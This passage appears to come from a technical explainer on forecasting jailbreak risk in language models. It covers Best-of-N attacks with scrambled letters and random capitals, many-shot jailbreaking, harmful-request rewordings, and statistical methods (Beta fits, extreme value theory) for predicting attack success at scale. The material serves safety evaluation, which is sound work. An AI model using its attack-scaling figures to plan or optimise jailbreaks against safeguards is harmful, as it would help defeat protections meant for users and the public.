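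A forecast over more attempts depends on how common requests with a very low per-attempt failure probability, p, are, because these are the only requests that have never failed after many attempts. A forecast over new requests depends instead on how common those with a very high p are. When N is no larger than the number of attempts tested, the unbiased formula given earlier applies, so no forecast over attempts is necessary.

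### A power law for repeated attempts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 harmful requests to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The alterations included scrambled letters and random capitals. The attack success rate at N attempts, ASR@N, roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b)

Forecasts from only the first 1,000 attempts missed the success rate at 10,000 by an average of 4.4 percentage points, or 4.6 points when similar tests with images and audio are included. The forecasts were consistently too low for models whose final success rate was high. The curve also applied only to this attack, because resubmitting the same requests unaltered raised the success rate much more slowly.

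A power law is surprising here because the chance that a single request is still unbroken after N attempts is (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance that one attempt breaks it, and this falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the power law by the variation in p between requests. After N attempts, the share of requests still unbroken is roughly the share with p below about 1/N, because the attempts have broken nearly all requests with p well above 1/N and very few with p well below it. If the share with p below 1/N shrinks as (1/N)ᵇ, so does the average of (1 − p)ᴺ across requests.

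They prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than a power law. This fits the explanation, because every request succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no large group of requests with a very low p.

### Fitting the spread of p

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, as *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had done for repeated attempts at solving problems. Its density is

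f(p) = p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The unbroken share after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)ᴺ only raises the second exponent by N, so the average is a ratio of two such constants:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) ≈ [ Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) ] · N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The term in square brackets does not depend on N, so the unbroken share falls as N^(−α). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law for any distribution of p that follows a power law near zero, not just the Beta distribution.

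A larger α means faster growth in the success rate. With α = 0.4, multiplying the number of attempts by ten leaves 40% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken, and with α = 0.8 it leaves 16%. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means rapid growth, which contradicts their formula.

To estimate α and β, they run each request n times, count its failures kᵢ, and choose the values that maximize

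Σᵢ log [ B(kᵢ + α, n − kᵢ + β) / B(α, β) ]

This likelihood treats a request with no failures as one whose p is probably low, instead of setting its p to zero. The forecast then starts from the measured success rate at n attempts:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored version. It uses β only indirectly, through the fit that produces α.

### One test result, three forecasts

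Suppose an evaluator runs 159 requests 100 times each, finds that 60% fail at least once, and estimates α at 0.4. The anchored formula multiplies the unbroken 40% by 0.1^0.4, or 0.398, which leaves 16% unbroken after 1,000 attempts. The forecast for ASR@1,000 is therefore 84%.

An evaluator who assumes that every request has the same p would predict very different rates. A shared p of 0.9% gives an ASR@N of 60% at 100 attempts and 99.99% at 1,000. Some requests may also never fail, for example because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues allow for this by adding a group with p = 0 to the Beta distribution. If a fifth of the requests are in that group, ASR@N cannot exceed 80%.

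The table compares the three models. The parameters of the third are chosen to match the second at one attempt and at 100.

| Attempts per request | One shared p | Beta, α = 0.4 | A fifth never fail, Beta for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 9% | 22% | 23% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 83% | 76% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 93% | 79% |

The Beta column shows 83% instead of 84% at 1,000 attempts because the power law is only approximate at 100.

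The test can easily rule out a shared p. If p were 0.9% for every request, fewer than one of the 159 requests would fail five or more times in 100 attempts, while the plain Beta model and the model with a ceiling both predict about 40. But the test can hardly distinguish these two models. Both predict about 64 requests with no failures. The plain Beta model predicts about 23 requests with exactly one failure and the model with a ceiling predicts 19, a difference smaller than the standard error.

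The confidence interval that Feng and colleagues propose does not account for this uncertainty. If the standard error of α were 0.05, the interval for ASR@1,000 would run from 80% to 87%, which excludes the 76% predicted by the model with a ceiling. The interval also treats ASR@100 as exact, but if the 159 requests are a sample from a larger set, ASR@100 has a standard error of about four percentage points.

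More attempts on the 64 unbroken requests would distinguish between the two models. After 900 more attempts on each, about 37 of the 64 requests would fail under the plain Beta model and about 25 under the model with a ceiling, a gap of roughly three standard errors. This would take 57,600 runs, or fewer if the evaluator stops testing each request at its first failure. Running 900 more attempts on every request in the test would take 143,100.

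### How well SABER predicted 1,000 attempts

Feng and colleagues tested 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges on 159 requests. They ran each request 10,000 times per combination to measure the true success rate at 1,000 attempts, then predicted that rate from 100 randomly chosen results per request. The anchored formula's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. The paper's introduction gives the average error as 1.25, but the 12 errors the paper lists average 1.66.

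The baseline is easy to beat because it puts each request's observed failure rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For N = 1,000, this predicts a 0% chance of failure for a request with no failures in 100 attempts and almost 100% for a request with even one. The overall forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore nearly the same as the success rate measured at 100, and its 12-point error is roughly the increase in the success rate between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

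In eight of the 12 combinations, the true rate was above 90%, which left little room for a large forecasting error. The worst miss was a forecast of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%, which means that 17.5% of requests were predicted to remain unbroken but only 11.4% did. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Even the lowest true rate was 72%, so the test does not show how the method performs on a model that resists nearly every request for the first 100 attempts.

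The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In the worked case, reaching 95% would take 100 · (0.40/0.05)^(1/0.4), or about 18,000 attempts per request. If α were 0.8, it would take about 1,300. In three of the tested combinations, Feng and colleagues used 200 results per request to predict 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These extrapolations are much shorter than the one to 18,000.

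A forecast of ASR@N also includes the judge's false positives. One of the judges in this test was the HarmBench classifier, and Biroli's audit implies that it has a false-positive rate of about 0.06%. At that rate, a request that never causes a real failure would have a 45% chance of being falsely flagged at least once in 1,000 attempts.

### Does the exponent stay constant?

The Beta model assumes that α stays the same however far the forecast extends. Biroli argues instead that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. Very low values of p would then be rarer than under any power law, so α would keep rising and attacks would succeed sooner than a Beta forecast predicts.

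With the values that Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the formula gives an exponent of about 0.5 at 100 attempts, 1.0 at 1,000 and 1.5 at 10,000. ASR@N rises from 63% at 100 attempts to 93% at 1,000 and 99.6% at 10,000. Keeping the exponent fixed at its value for 100 attempts would give 88% at 1,000 attempts and 96% at 10,000, with about nine times as many requests left unbroken at 10,000.

Biroli's model has five parameters. When fitted to at most 100 altered versions of each request, it predicted success rates at 10,000. A rising exponent would also explain why most of Feng and colleagues' forecasts were too low. However, the main fits rely on the judge Granite Guardian, and Biroli's own audit found that most of its flags were wrong. Biroli repeated the analysis with the HarmBench classifier and with flags that both judges agreed on, but at 10,000 attempts even rare false alarms can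 change how many requests appear to have a very low p.

A limited set of requests can also make the law appear to change. Once only one request is left unbroken, the expected unbroken share falls exponentially because it depends on a single p. Biroli argues that this explains reports of power laws turning into exponential growth. An evaluator who sees such a change should check how many requests it depends on.

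### Forecasting the worst of many new requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses the other extrapolation. It estimates the probability p that a request elicits a particular behavior, called the elicitation probability, for a few hundred requests. It then forecasts the highest p among tens of thousands more requests from the same source.

Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. They first convert each p into a score:

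s = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family. For high scores, this gives a straight line:

ln(share of requests with a score above s) ≈ c − d · s

They fit c and d to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the point where the share equals 1/n. The score at that point is the forecast for the worst of n requests.

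For example, suppose that among 1,000 tested requests the highest p is 0.1% and the tenth highest is 0.01%. The values of −ln p are 6.9 and 9.2. A line through these two points multiplies −ln p by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in the number of requests:

| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst request | Forecast of its p |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2% |
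| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 5% |

These forecasts are rough because so few points determine the line. Even if the scores follow the assumed pattern exactly, a slope estimated from ten values has a standard error of about a third. In the example, that error alone could put the forecast for 100,000 requests anywhere between 0.9% and 4%. If the estimates of p come from repeated sampling, the inputs with the ten highest estimates also need fresh runs before the line is fitted, like any inputs chosen for their bad results.

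Jones and colleagues tested the method on up to 100,000 machine-written requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. To save computation, they usually measured the probability that a model would write one specific harmful sentence, or a key word in that sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. This measurement leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

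Forecasts of the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, made from only 100 to 1,000 requests, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, this rose to 86%. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. The errors fell from about two orders of magnitude with 100 test requests to 1.3 with 1,000.

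In a smaller experiment that was closer to ordinary safety testing, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained the key word. Their forecasts of the highest p were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about three when the highest p in the test set was used as the forecast. But these forecasts extended to at most 10,000 requests, and an answer can contain a key word without giving useful instructions.

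The highest p matters most when an attacker may find the worst request and reuse it. For a service with many users who each ask once, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one failure across all requests, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk:

1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

If requests fail independently, the chance that none of them fails is the product of their individual chances of not failing. A million requests that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure therefore have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 requests to forecast this risk for up to 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the bell-curve method.

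### New wordings and new requests

Many new messages are rewordings of old requests. In the paraphrase experiment described earlier, Angell and colleagues tested 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, p rose from 0.000013% with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording.

Direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers each to the original and the worst rewording of 100 requests:

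| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Some rewordings also changed the meaning. In one published example, the user admits wanting to trick a shop into giving a refund, but in the reworded version the user only asks for help with a disputed charge. Differences like this may explain part of the change in p.

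Angell and colleagues then tested whether estimates for some wordings could predict the worst case among others. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a test set and the remaining 70% to a simulated deployment. If F(τ) is the share of the test set with p at or below a threshold τ, the chance that at least one of n new wordings has a p above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of the test wordings have a p above 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new wordings will too. At several thresholds, the predictions closely matched the results in the other 70%.

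The split was random across wordings, so nearly every one of the 309 requests had rewordings in both groups. This made the task easier than predicting failures on new requests. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of requests already tested. To test forecasts for new requests, an evaluator should keep all the wordings of a request in the same group.

The formula also uses the observed shares directly, whereas Jones and colleagues fit a line to the highest values. This avoids an assumption about the tail, but the method cannot predict any wording worse than those tested. If none of about 2,300 test wordings has a p above 50%, the method predicts that no new wording will. But if the test wordings were sampled independently, the zero-failure bound still allows that up to 0.13% of wordings could exceed 50%. At that rate, 5,400 new wordings would almost certainly include at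 least one with a p above 50%.

### What breaks a forecast

Every method above assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from a risky group with a p of 5%, and the others almost never fail. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of including none from that group. The ten highest scores would then come only from ordinary requests, and extending the line to a million requests would miss about 100 risky ones and the five or so failures they would produce. Choosing a different extreme-value family would not fix this, because the data include no requests from the risky group.

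User behavior can also change after release. If the risky group grew from one request in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a million requests to the same model would produce about 50 failures instead of five. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that people may use a more capable model in new ways. They did not test such changes, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests.

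Adaptive attackers cause a different problem because they look for an attack with a higher p instead of repeating the tested one. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with random alterations alone. They needed only 274 when they added many-shot jailbreaking, which puts many examples of compliant answers before the request. A forecast based on the plain attack would have overstated the number of attempts by a factor of 22. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) likewise find in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that adversarial prompts can change the growth in successes from slow and polynomial to exponential.

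A model update can change the whole distribution of p. Feng and colleagues caution that α and β describe one set of requests under one combination of attack, model and judge. For the same attack and judge, they estimated α at 0.16 for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.44 for Llama 3.1 8B. After ten times as many attempts, about 69% of the previously unbroken requests would remain unbroken on GPT-4.1-mini and about 4% on Llama 3.1 8B. Two versions of one model may differ less, but an evaluator would need to run a new sample and refit the distribution to find out.

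Before relying on a forecast, an evaluator can test the method on data already collected, for example by predicting the results at 1,000 attempts from the first 100, or the worst p in a held-out group of requests. This test can reveal a poor fit within the range of the data. It can't detect changes in users or attacks after the data were collected, so evaluators of a live system need to compare the forecast regularly with new results.
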